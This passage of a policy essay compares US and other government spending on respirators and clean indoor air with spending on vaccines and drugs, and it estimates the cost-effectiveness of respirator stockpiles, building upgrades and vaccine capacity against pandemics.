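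Prevention also has limits that more attention won't remove. Sandberg reviewed historical attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found that none was completely effective. Bans tended to fail when the technology was cheap, easy to hide and accessible to many people, and parts of biotechnology are becoming more like this.

### What the argument is worth in a budget

Shulman's calculation suggests a rule for comparing projects. If the expected harm from misuse of a medical project is a fraction h of its expected benefit, its net value is 1 − h times that benefit. A barrier project with no misuse risk is therefore equally valuable per dollar if its expected benefit per dollar is 1 − h times the medical project's.

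| Misuse harm as a share of benefit | Good a barrier must do per dollar to match |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% as much |
| 10% | 90% as much |
| 67% (Shulman's illustration) | 33% as much |
| 100% or more | Any good at all |

Nobody has reliable estimates of h. It is probably close to zero for trials, factories and stockpiles, so misuse risk should decide only between projects that are otherwise nearly equal. It could exceed 100 percent for a few experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and funders should refuse to fund those even if respirators did not exist. The argument is therefore more useful for choosing among medical projects than for moving money out of medicine. Founders Pledge tells donors to prioritize projects with low misuse risk, but its list of promising investments includes both medical countermeasure platforms and protective equipment.

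The value of h also depends on which benefits a funder counts. Suppose a vaccine project prevents 100 units of harm, 98 from ordinary disease and 2 from the worst pandemics, but misuse adds 1 unit of harm in the worst pandemics. For a health minister who counts all of the harm prevented, misuse cancels 1 percent of the benefit. For a philanthropist who counts only the worst pandemics, it cancels 50 percent, so a barrier project half as effective against those pandemics would do as much good. Much of the disagreement over how seriously to take misuse may come from this difference in goals, and better information about the research would not resolve that part.

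## How much is spent on them, and why is it not more?

The main US budget for civilian biodefense, set out in ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), has no line for respirators or air cleaning. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the US health department that develops and stockpiles medical countermeasures. It and three other health agencies received $6.7 billion for this work in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The closest item to a respirator budget is $23 million, about a third of 1 percent of the total, for NIOSH, the institute that certifies respirators.

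This comparison makes physical defenses look more neglected than they are. ASPR's total excludes emergency funds, military programs and its own office for domestic manufacturing, and the government has often paid for protective equipment in ways like these. The total also includes spending on nerve agent antidotes and radiation treatments, and ASPR says the figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are too high. A fairer comparison would have to add up spending on individual contracts and programs.

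### What the money buys

The White House tried to fund both medical and passive defenses in *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on top of existing budgets. The plan would have given $41 billion to vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and $3.1 billion, about a thirteenth as much, to better protective equipment and cleaner buildings combined. Its scientific appendix covered only the medical defenses.

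In March 2022, the administration asked Congress for $40 billion for countermeasures, which Congress did not provide (The White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). The request grouped protective equipment with vaccines, drugs and tests in a single line, so nobody can tell how much would have gone to protective equipment.

The US government funds research on clean indoor air through BREATHE, a program run by ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research. ARPA-H announced up to $156 million over five years for four teams (*BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*), and The New York Times (2026) gives the figure as $150 million.

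Larger sums have gone to manufacturing. During COVID-19, the government awarded 3M $75.2 million and $125.4 million to expand N95 production, according to ASPR. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists a January 2024 order worth up to $141.3 million to maintain N95 production for just over six years. *Remember the shortage of medical gowns during COVID* (Seitz, 2024) reports that the government also arranged for at least $350 million worth of medical gowns.

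Purchases of elastomeric respirators look tiny by comparison. SAM Daily's *Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators* (2021) records a $4.06 million contract with the manufacturer MSA in July 2021, and a second SAM Daily notice records one for $3.64 million with another supplier. At about $30 per mask, the two contracts would have paid for roughly 250,000 masks, less than 1 percent of the 30 million that Snyder-Beattie wants.

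On the medical side, ASPR's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take products through the later stages of development. Project BioShield then buys the first supplies, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores and replaces them. The 2026 figures for these programs come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

| Item | Kind | Period | Amount | Source |
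|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings in the 2021 plan | Physical | 7–10 years, proposed | $3.1 billion | The White House |
| BREATHE | Physical | 5 years | Up to $156 million | ARPA-H |
| Expanding N95 production at 3M | Physical | COVID-19 period | $201 million | ASPR |
| Sustaining N95 production | Physical | 2024–2030 | Up to $141 million | HigherGov |
| Medical gowns | Physical | Reported in 2024 | At least $350 million | Seitz |
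| Elastomeric half masks | Physical | 2021 | $7.7 million | SAM Daily |
| NIOSH's countermeasure work | Mainly physical | Fiscal 2025 | $23 million | ASPR |
| All biosecurity grants by Coefficient Giving | Mixed | 2026, expected | Over $100 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Mainly medical | Fiscal 2026 | $1.0 billion | ASPR |
| Vaccines, drugs and tests in the 2021 plan | Medical | 7–10 years, proposed | $41.0 billion | The White House |
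| NIH countermeasure research | Medical | Fiscal 2025 | $2.9 billion | ASPR |
| BARDA advanced development | Medical | Fiscal 2026 | $1.05 billion | ASPR |
| Project BioShield | Medical | Fiscal 2026 | $850 million | ASPR |
| Pandemic influenza program | Medical | Fiscal 2026 | $308 million | ASPR |

BREATHE and the N95 production order cost about $54 million a year when spread evenly over their terms. Adding NIOSH's $23 million brings the total to $77 million, slightly more than 1 percent of the $6.7 billion. The true total could be much higher, because the stockpile spent another $352 million in fiscal 2025 on "sustainment", which may include upkeep of protective equipment. Even if all of that had gone to respirators, the share for physical defenses would have been below 7 percent.

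Private donors matter more here than they do in medicine. Coefficient Giving's expected $100 million covers all its biosecurity grants, but if, for illustration, a quarter of it went to physical defenses, that would add about a third to the $77 million. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on respirators, far-UVC and glycol vapors, also channels philanthropic money, so adding its budget to those of its donors would count some dollars twice.

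### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The 2026 budget kept the existing pattern. The law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* dates to February 3, 2026, raised BARDA's development fund from $1.015 billion to $1.05 billion, Project BioShield from $825 million to $850 million and the stockpile from $980 million to $1 billion.

For 2027, the administration wants to cut BARDA's fund to $760 million and Project BioShield to $725 million. ASPR's largest proposed increase, from $2.4 million to $327 million, would go to a program that runs a reserve of drug ingredients. None of the new money is for respirators or air cleaning.

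Cutting a medical program does not automatically increase support for physical defenses. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, but officials said they would favor other vaccine platforms instead.

Medical planners also say they are short of money. ASPR and its partner agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion for 2025 through 2029, and that they would fall $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. Congress then gave BARDA and the stockpile more than the administration had proposed. Keeping their funding at the levels Congress passed would narrow the gap by about $2.7 billion.

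The agencies prepared the estimate "without regard to competing priorities", so it shows what they thought the country needed better than an ordinary budget would. They wanted BARDA's annual funding to rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year, but NIOSH's to grow only from $23 million to $35 million by 2029. NIOSH's five-year total is 0.2 percent of the whole, and competition for limited money can't explain so small a share.

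### Germany spent more on air, for a while

Germany's federal government offered €500 million for ventilation systems in public buildings during COVID-19, and another €200 million in July 2021 for portable air purifiers in schools and day care. In March 2022, it approved up to about €2.9 billion through 2029 to keep vaccine factories on standby. The €700 million offered for clean air was about a quarter of the amount approved for vaccine capacity. In the 2021 American plan, the amount for physical defenses was a thirteenth of the amount for medical ones.

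The comparison is rough because the German vaccine figure leaves out research grants and the doses, and some of the money offered may not have been spent. But it shows that a rich country can find hundreds of millions for indoor air when parents are worried about schools. The air programs were a response to COVID-19, whereas the vaccine contracts were meant to outlast it.

### The list that limits Project BioShield

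*Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, by Jacob Swett and Aman Patel, gives the main institutional explanation for why the United States spends so little. Both work for Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes these tools, so their account needs checking against the budget documents.

Swett and Patel's first explanation is the law that restricts Project BioShield to threats on an official list. ASPR confirms the restriction and says the list has 17 threats, including chemical and radiological ones. Swett and Patel say the Department of Homeland Security, which decides what goes on the list, has been slow to add new threats.

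The restriction is well documented, but it applies to only a small part of the money, since Project BioShield received 12 percent of the $6.7 billion in 2025. BARDA's development fund can already support products that work against many pathogens, and about a third of the five-year estimate, $22.5 billion, is for "threat-agnostic" or "multi-threat" work. Most of the work ASPR describes as such is medical, including broad-spectrum antivirals, adaptable vaccine platforms and tests that read a microbe's genes. Officials have accepted the argument for preparing against unknown pathogens but have applied it mainly to medicine.

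The list doesn't obviously rule out respirators either, since it includes anthrax and smallpox, and a good respirator keeps out anthrax spores and smallpox virus. Project BioShield already pays for some products that are not drugs, including a burn dressing. A respirator maker might still fail some other legal test, and a ceiling lamp would be even harder to present as a medical product. Removing the list would help most with threats not yet on it, such as mirror bacteria.

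GAO, the US Congress's audit office, provides evidence that the official threats shape purchases. From 2015 through 2021, the health department committed nearly $5 billion, excluding COVID-19 funding, to medical countermeasures for the stockpile, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. The money came from the stockpile's own budget, so officials focus on listed threats even when they spend outside the one fund that the law restricts.

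### No agency to take a filter from laboratory to warehouse

Swett and Patel's second explanation is that air filtration, far-UVC, glycol vapors and better respirators have no place in the federal portfolio for advanced research. They compare this with the early history of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which at first worked almost entirely on space technology and later helped develop stealth aircraft and the internet. That history is a reason to give an agency freedom to choose its projects, but it doesn't show that the agency would choose filters.

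The budget documents support much of this explanation. A new drug for a rare threat can draw on a separate budget at each stage. NIH pays for early research, BARDA for late trials, Project BioShield for the first purchase and the stockpile for replacements. By March 2026, BARDA's funding had contributed to 110 approvals, licenses and clearances by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). NIOSH tests respirators and advises on which to buy, but it has no comparable fund for developing and buying them.

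Stockpile purchases also depend on what officials call a requirement, a formal statement of which products the country needs and how many. Without a requirement for reusable respirators, a stockpile manager has no official shortage of them to report. *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025), an advocacy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asks Congress to order officials to issue one. According to the brief, the great majority of respirators in the stockpile are disposable and foreign-made, although one reusable respirator can replace hundreds of disposable ones.

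No office is responsible for these tools from research through purchase, but "no home" is still an exaggeration. The FDA counts protective equipment among the medical countermeasures it reviews, and the CDC plans a research program on respirators for future pandemics. BREATHE is a federal home for at least some work on indoor air, and ARPA-H has since described a second program, PRO-MICROBE, under the same manager.

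Creating an office or a committee might not be enough to get funding. The White House's *First Annual Report on Progress* (2022) describes a new interagency committee to coordinate the science and technology goals of the 2021 plan, yet the 2026 wish list has no line for clean air. A presidential order can change a budget quickly. One directed ASPR to fill the reserve of drug ingredients, the reserve began operating in December 2025, and the administration then asked for $327 million.

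### Patents, profits and lobbying

A third explanation is that no company can make enough money from filters to justify lobbying for public funding. HEPA filters are decades old, and any company can sell one. If a manufacturer paid for a large trial showing that purifiers prevent influenza, the result would help its competitors sell their purifiers too. By contrast, when a drug company pays for a trial, competitors can't copy the drug until its patent expires.

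This could help explain why companies have funded so few infection trials, but it explains government spending less well. Governments pay for anthrax vaccines because hardly anyone else will. ASPR describes Project BioShield's purchases as a "market guarantee" for companies whose products have little or no commercial market. Officials could offer respirator makers the same guarantee, and the 2024 order to sustain N95 production is a step in that direction.

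Lobbying may help explain why passive defenses don't get more funding. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition that campaigns for medical countermeasure funding, asked for about $4.4 billion for BARDA, Project BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile in 2027, 37 percent more than Congress provided for 2026. It cites more than 200 products in development, and each developer has a reason to defend the budget every year.

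But respirator makers do have some political influence. Roll Call's *Masks stack up in US warehouses as nurses reuse N95 respirators* (2021) found that the five largest federal respirator contracts were worth $519 million in total, including $173 million for 3M and $148 million for Honeywell. One of the new American mask makers complained that "3M has more lobbyists than I have employees". For a company as large as 3M, though, pandemic respirators are a small part of the business, whereas a firm with one anthrax drug may depend on the government to survive.

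Organized groups are on record asking for medical funding. Their efforts, or the lack of patents on filters, may have caused the spending gap, but this is conjecture.

### Who is responsible for infection in indoor air?

American regulators require clean drinking water, and utilities spend heavily to provide it, but no federal rule limits pathogens in the air of ordinary offices and schools. ARPA-H says that Americans do more to monitor and reduce threats in outdoor air than in the air of their homes, schools and workplaces. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, proposed a rule on indoor air quality in 1994, aimed largely at tobacco smoke, and withdrew it in 2001.

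OSHA's respirator rule does not fill the gap. The National Academies explain that it requires employers to run a respirator program only where respirators are necessary to protect employees' health. Elsewhere, offering and wearing them is voluntary. A hospital ward with tuberculosis patients may therefore have trained staff and fitted respirators, while an electricity control room has neither.

The lack of rules requiring cleaner air probably reduces spending by landlords, schools and employers, who have little reason to pay to prevent infections that occur elsewhere. It explains less about the federal budget. If regulators required cleaner air, building owners would pay most of the cost, and the government might reasonably spend less on purifiers itself, although regulation could also lead it to spend more.

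### Money that arrives with the crisis

The best-documented explanation is that governments buy protective equipment in a crisis and neglect it afterward. Fortune (2020) describes one such cycle. Congress funded the stockpile in 2006 to prepare for pandemic influenza, and officials used much of the stock during the 2009 pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, about 13 million N95s were left, less than one disposable mask for each of the 16 million vital workers in the RAND estimate. Seitz also reported that officials had not regularly restocked protective equipment before COVID-19.

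Buying protective equipment during the crisis was expensive. Britain's health department spent about £12.1 billion on it in 2020–21, then wrote down its value by £8.7 billion in that year's accounts. More than half of the loss came from falling prices, because the department had bought when every other country was buying too. Much of the equipment was gloves and gowns, which do little against an airborne disease. Britain spent more on physical protection that year than the US health department spends on medical countermeasures in a normal year.

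The decline afterward has begun again. In fiscal 2025, the US stockpile closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and a third that had held ultra-cold products. ASPR says this freed almost $38 million that year and would free about $48 million the next. Closing a half-empty warehouse may be sensible, and bulky disposable masks cost a lot to store. But the savings went to "other priority projects", and ASPR does not say that any involved respirators.

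Medical programs are neglected too, but they have stable annual funding. BARDA's development fund received $950 million in 2023, $1.015 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and $1.05 billion in 2026. Project BioShield received between $820 million and $850 million in each of those years. No respirator program in ASPR's budget has regular funding on that scale. When emergency money ends, vaccine developers can still seek money from an annual budget, while mask makers mostly have to rely on ordinary customers, few of whom kept buying from them after COVID-19.

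The 2027 request would also cut the medical programs, which could weaken this distinction. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, many critics were already objecting to deep cuts in preparedness during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola in 2026. If Congress accepted the cuts, physical defenses would receive a larger share of spending without receiving any more money.

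### The attraction of new biotechnology

Supporters of simple tools often suspect that officials and scientists prefer exciting inventions, and BREATHE fits this suspicion. Its four teams are developing biosensors that detect airborne microbes or allergens, using gene-editing chemistry, electrical signals, a printed grid of genetic tests, and miniature antibodies. Software then estimates the risk and triggers more ventilation or disinfection in the building. The agency says prototypes were ready to show nine months after the awards.

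With sensors, a school could run loud or expensive equipment only when the risk was high, and an early detection might reveal an outbreak. But a sensor designed to recognize particular microbes loses some of the advantage of a filter, which works on any particle. Sensors also leave open the simpler question of whether running enough ordinary purifiers all day would prevent infections. One team plans to demonstrate its system in 60 schools, about as many as Dutch researchers thought a good purifier trial would need. If the team also counted illnesses in comparison schools, the demonstration could help answer that question too.

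BARDA has similar priorities. It recently launched a $100 million prize competition for new antiviral drugs, equal to nearly two-thirds of BREATHE's five-year budget. The 2021 plan promised to "transform" the country's medical defenses and compared its management to that of the Apollo moon program.

A taste for novelty does not explain some of the other spending. The stockpile's largest purchases are antibiotics, smallpox vaccine and other established products, and the health department abandoned 22 mRNA projects in 2025. Familiarity with medicine explains these choices better. The agencies in charge employ mostly people who know how to develop and approve drugs, so they look for medical answers, old or new. This explanation is also conjecture, although it fits both the wish list and the mRNA decision.

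### Perhaps funders have noticed the weak trials

Funders may also be spending little out of caution. Purifiers did not clearly reduce infections in the better school and nursing home trials, and far-UVC's effect on infection rates has hardly been tested. An official who read those trials could reasonably decline to equip 100,000 schools.

Whether officials reasoned this way is also conjecture, because in its budget documents ASPR justifies what it buys but does not explain what it leaves out. The explanation also fits some tools much better than others.

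It is weakest for respirators, because officials routinely accept indirect evidence for medicines against rare diseases. When human trials would be unethical or impractical, the FDA can approve a drug based on animal studies. Even a trial during an outbreak may not show whether a vaccine works. In December 2025, Ethiopia began a trial of a BARDA-supported Marburg vaccine, which 527 people received. No further cases appeared, so the trial yielded data on safety and immune response but could not show whether the vaccine prevents the disease. BARDA will use those data to continue development.

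Like an antibody measurement, a respirator's fit factor shows that the product does something that should prevent infection, but doesn't prove that it will. Fit may be the better guide, since physicists understand filtration better than immunologists understand immunity to Marburg. An official who accepts one kind of indirect evidence has little reason to reject the other, though doubts remain about whether people would keep their respirators on.

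Caution about buying is easier to defend for purifiers and lamps, because colds and influenza return every winter and researchers can test these devices directly. But that caution is not a reason to avoid research. If funders hesitate because the trials were small or the purifiers weak, the obvious response would be to pay for a larger trial of stronger ones. Otherwise, low spending keeps the evidence thin, which in turn discourages more spending.

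### When is a small budget too small?

None of this proves that physical defenses are underfunded. A country can spend a hundred times as much on medicines as on respirators and still have the balance right, because medicines cost much more to develop. A single vaccine can take years of laboratory work and trials with thousands of volunteers, whereas working respirators are already on sale.

If the US government bought 30 million elastomeric respirators at $30 each, it would spend $900 million, slightly more than Project BioShield receives in a year. If they lasted ten years, the average cost would be $90 million a year, excluding storage and replacement filters. ASPR estimates that it needs about $280 million a year for anthrax alone, so even a government that fully accepted the case for respirators would spend far more on medicine.

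Annual budgets are also a poor measure of a stockpile. A government that filled its warehouses last year might spend almost nothing this year and still be better protected than one that spends more to replace disposable masks every few years. A better measure would be the number of reusable respirators in working order and the number of workers who could get one within a few days.

Public budgets also leave out private purchases. Worldwide sales of home air purifiers are forecast at $14.1 billion for 2026, more than twice what the US health department spends on countermeasures in a year. Home purifiers are no substitute for equipment in power stations, but these sales mean that the claim that society spends almost nothing on clean air could only be true of government biodefense budgets.

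Unmet need is not a reliable test of underfunding either, because the people who list the needs want the money. ASPR's agencies say they need about twice what they would get, which by that test leaves medical countermeasures short by tens of billions of dollars. Advocates of physical defenses can list unmet needs too. To show underfunding, they would have to show that the next dollar would prevent more harm if spent on respirators or purifiers than it does where it goes now.

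The budgets do show neglect in a narrower sense. Officials who were invited to ignore all competing priorities asked for $66.9 billion, with no separate sum for reusable respirators or cleaner air. ASPR may have been right to leave these out, but it has published no comparison showing that they are worse value than another antiviral, and the request gives no sign that anyone compared them.

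## How does their cost-effectiveness compare with that of vaccines, surveillance and prevention?

A respirator in a warehouse, a lamp in a classroom ceiling and a vaccine factory on standby all cost money now to reduce a loss that may never come. One formula can therefore cover all of them:

benefit per dollar = (p × s × L + E) / C

A program's expected benefit in a given year is the chance that a pandemic starts, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss the program would avert, plus the value of everyday benefits such as fewer colds. This can be compared with the program's cost. Suppose a pandemic that would cost a country $10 trillion has a 2 percent chance of starting each year. A program that averted 1 percent of the loss would be worth $2 billion a year, even with no everyday benefits. The same calculation works for prevention, because stopping a fifth of pandemics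 averts a fifth of the expected loss.

Most of the guesswork is in estimating s. For a stockpile, s depends on whether the masks arrive in time, whether people keep wearing them and whether a vaccine has already made them unnecessary. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of turning out in the stockpile's favor, the stockpile would avert at most an eighth of the loss on average.

When two programs protect against the same pandemic, p and L are the same for both, so a dispute about how likely pandemics are can't change which program is better. The dispute does matter when the programs work best against different kinds of pandemic. Respirators help most when a disease is frightening enough that people wear them, while clean indoor air and faster vaccines also help in milder pandemics.

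### The price of a respirator stockpile

The four-pillars plan would give the United States 30 million elastomeric respirators for less than $500 million, or about $17 each. But it also prices half masks at $20 to $80 each, which would make the total $600 million to $2.4 billion. US departments bought about 2.7 million elastomerics in 2023 and 2024, by Snyder-Beattie's count, but subtracting those from the 30 million would still leave only about $18 in the budget for each remaining respirator.

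A bulk order should cost less than retail, and some overseas manufacturers say they can make a mask for under $5, but the plan needs masks that filter exhaled air. One such model sells for about $40 with filters. At that price, the masks alone would cost $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion Snyder-Beattie expects to cover respirators, hardened buildings and detection together. The budget therefore assumes cheaper masks, and today's prices are probably about twice what it allows.

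The yearly cost of stockpiling reusable respirators depends on how long their parts last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates about $3 per worker per year. It gives the facepiece a shelf life of ten years but the filters only five, so $3 a year covers a second set of filters only if the mask is cheap.

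The most detailed published comparison is a 2015 model by Baracco and colleagues, reprinted in the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019). It covers only health workers in a severe pandemic and spreads the purchase cost over a five-year shelf life.

| Stockpile | Respirators per million people | Yearly cost per million people | Yearly cost for 320 million people |
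|---|---|---|---|
| N95s, one per patient contact | 6,112,500 | $512,000–1,001,000 | $164–320 million |
| N95s, each used five times | 1,222,500 | $103,000–201,000 | $33–64 million |
| Elastomeric half masks | 10,612 | $74,000–127,000 | $24–41 million |
| Powered respirators | 2,653 | $18.3–18.5 million | $5.9 billion |

Elastomerics are much more cost-effective than single-use N95s but only slightly more so than reused N95s, and that small advantage depends on the price of filters. A footnote in the National Academies report lists three sets of filters per mask at $25 a set. That is probably a misprint, because the report's totals are correct only if a set costs $2.50, and *A Systematic Review of the Costs Relating to Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* lists the same filters at $2.80 in 2020 dollars. Replacement filters now sell for about $10. At that price, the elastomeric stockpile would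 cost $39 to $56 million a year, about the same as reused N95s, but the N95s would protect people less because they lose their fit with reuse.

The gap widens again in a long emergency. If 16 million vital workers each used one N95 a day for 130 days, they would need about 2.1 billion, which would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Elastomerics for the same workers would cost $640 million at $40 each. The Federation of American Scientists counts 50 million essential workers, more than the RAND study does. It calculates that the 540 million N95s in the national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted them only about ten days.

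Baracco and colleagues' figures imply a cost of $7 to $12 per elastomeric per year. For 30 million masks, the plausible range is therefore about $90 million (using the $3 estimate) to $360 million a year. These figures leave out distribution, fit testing, training and cleaning. At hospitals in British Columbia, fit-testing sessions took 10 to 15 minutes longer per person with elastomerics. Most of these omitted costs arise only in an emergency, so they add little to the expected yearly cost. Delivering 30 million masks at an assumed $10 each would be a one-time cost of $300 million.

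### Would the stockpile be worth it?

The table uses a round cost of $200 million a year and a pandemic that would kill a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people. It shows the cost per life the stockpile could be expected to save, for different guesses about the chance of such a pandemic and the share of deaths averted.

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | 50% of deaths averted | 10% averted | 1% averted |
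|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $12,000 | $59,000 | $590,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $120,000 | $590,000 | $5.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.2 million | $5.9 million | $59 million |

US agencies typically spend up to about $10 million to save a life, and every entry except the last is below that. A government could doubt that such a pandemic will happen this century and that respirators would do much, and still find the purchase worthwhile, unless it was very confident on both points.

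However, an expected-value calculation can make almost any cheap precaution against a huge disaster look good. Nobody has measured the 1 in 10,000 chance or the 10 percent share. The result is more useful for showing how little the stockpile has to achieve to justify its cost than for ranking it against programs with better evidence.

### What changes if extinction counts

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated how much more a program is worth if it also protects future generations. They calculated the cost per life-year saved as C/(N × L × R), where C is the program's cost, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event and R is the share of the risk the program removes. This is the inverse of the formula above, without the everyday benefits.

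Their example is a program to bring every country's health system up to minimum international standards, which would cost about $250 billion over a century. They assumed that it would reduce the risk from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because someone designing a pathogen to cause extinction would probably plan for it to defeat medicine. Extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 life-years if Earth's population would otherwise have stayed at 10 billion for the next 1.6 million years.

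They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways:

- At a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100. With that as the upper estimate, each life-year costs between 13 cents and $5.
- A risk assessment put the yearly chance that a US laboratory accident would start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. Each life-year then costs $31 to $1,600.
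- Deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks follow a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. Extending the pattern to events that kill more than 5 billion people gives $18 to $50.

By comparison, reducing the risk of attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. The estimated cost per life-year of reducing extinction risk is far lower, even though the highest and lowest estimates of that risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

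Most of that advantage comes from benefits to people not yet born. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5 percent a year, the survey estimate rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The laboratory estimate rose to at least $330,000 and the one based on wars and attacks to at least $190,000, so by those two estimates ordinary health care would be a better buy. They thought the risk of extinction had to exceed about 1 in 10,000 a year for their program to be worth its cost for people alive now and in the near future.

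Counting future generations multiplies the value of every program that reduces extinction risk by the same factor, so the best program is still the one that removes the largest share of that risk per dollar. A worldwide stockpile of respirators covering the same proportion of people as the American one would cost about 24 times as much, or $480 billion over a century. It would have to remove about 2 percent of the extinction risk to be as cost-effective as the health-system program. Supporters of the four-pillars plan expect it to remove at least half of the worst risks, which would make even a program at this price about 25 times as cost-effective as health systems. But anyone who thinks that a pathogen able to kill everyone would also get past a half mask should prefer the health-system program.

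### Clean air in every public building

Equipping buildings costs far more. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that upgrading all US public buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion. It values a 1 percent cut in the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at $100 billion. An earlier draft estimated $214 billion for commercial buildings and valued each 1 percent cut in the risk of a pandemic twice as bad at $200 billion.

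On the revised figures, the upgrade seems to pay for itself if it cuts the risk by 1.2 to 4.2 percent. But this calculation treats the pandemic as certain, because it values a 1 percent cut at $100 billion, which is 1 percent of $10 trillion, roughly the value of a million American lives at $10 million each. If such a pandemic comes every 50 years and the equipment lasts 20, the country can expect 0.4 of them in that time, and the break-even cut rises to between 3 and 10.5 percent. Electricity and maintenance costs would raise it further.

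1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities expect ideal adoption to cut transmission by 30 to 75 percent. Harm may fall by a smaller percentage, because a contagious disease can still reach most people, only more slowly. The next table uses a standard epidemic formula for a disease that each carrier passes to three others on average. It assumes that harm is proportional to the number of infections and that nobody changes their behavior.

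| Cut in transmission | Share of people infected | Cut in infections | Value over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | None | None |
| 10% | 92% | 3% | $110 billion |
| 30% | 82% | 13% | $500 billion |
| 52.5% (their median) | 53% | 44% | $1.7 trillion |
| 75% | Almost none | Nearly 100% | $4 trillion |

If cleaner air cuts transmission by 30 percent or more, it pays for itself even at the highest price. At 10 percent, which would be consistent with the better trials in schools and nursing homes, the pandemic benefit alone would not cover even the lowest price. Cutting the $29 billion yearly cost of influenza by a fifth would save about $116 billion over 20 years, almost enough to pay for the cheapest version even if no pandemic occurred, but the evidence for that benefit comes from the same uncertain trials.

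The cost of upper-room ultraviolet lamps is also disputed. A commenter on the report estimated it at about $100 a year for each equivalent air change per hour, compared with roughly $14 in the report. The commenter doubted that lamps achieve hundreds of air changes per hour in real rooms, noting that many of the high figures come from computer models or from tests on coronaviruses, which ultraviolet light kills unusually easily. One of the report's writers agreed that this skepticism was warranted.

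### Faster vaccines and larger factories

Economists have studied the value of vaccines in more depth. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate that the world's expected losses from pandemics are $712 billion a year. This figure is the sum of p × L over pandemics of every size. Deaths make up 73 percent of it, lost output 16 percent and lost schooling 11 percent.

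Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used these losses to assess a program of spare vaccine factories. The program would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that, and would let the world vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion. With future spending discounted at 4 percent a year, the program's total cost is about $185 billion, so the net gain is nearly $3 per dollar spent. If preventing deaths is the only benefit counted, the program costs about $4,000 per year of life saved.

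That figure is a benchmark for respirators. Suppose each person who dies in the extreme pandemic loses 40 years of life. A $200 million stockpile that averted half of the deaths would be as cost-effective as the vaccine factories if the pandemic had a yearly chance of about 1 in 14,000, or 0.7 percent per century. If the stockpile averted only a tenth of the deaths, the chance would have to be about 1 in 2,700 a year. Respirators should come before the factories only if the pandemic is more likely than these break-even chances.

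Developing vaccines sooner could be even better value. The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a dangerous pathogen. CEPI, the international coalition that funds much of this work, estimates in *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) that meeting this target would have prevented more than 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths, $1.4 trillion in lost productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) reports a gain of $14.35 trillion, about ten times as much, because it puts a money value on the years of life saved. With more factories and stronger health systems, the number of deaths prevented rises to 11 million.

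Preparing to meet the 100-day target might cost about $2 billion a year worldwide. One group of modelers assumed in 2026 that the preparatory work would cost $700 million a year for 15 years, and that reserving factory capacity for 2.5 billion doses a year would cost another $1.3 billion annually. The total is less than half the cost of equipping the world's vital workers with respirators, partly because a single research program can serve every country while each worker needs a separate mask. But the doses themselves would cost billions more in a pandemic, and nobody knows whether $700 million a year is enough to reach the target. CEPI acknowledges that fragmented financing still holds the mission back.

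Another model, cited in *Pandemic preparedness and response*, gives a 27.5 percent chance of a pandemic as devastating as COVID-19 within ten years, falling to 8.1 percent if vaccines are available within 100 days. The 8.1 percent excludes pandemics that kill slightly fewer people than COVID-19 but are still disasters, so the 70 percent drop in probability does not mean harm would fall by 70 percent.

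Glennerster and colleagues say in their chapter that one could make a similar case for masks, drugs or tests, and that they chose vaccines partly because a large literature supports them. Physical defenses may look worse in comparisons like these because fewer economists have studied them.

### Surveillance and prevention

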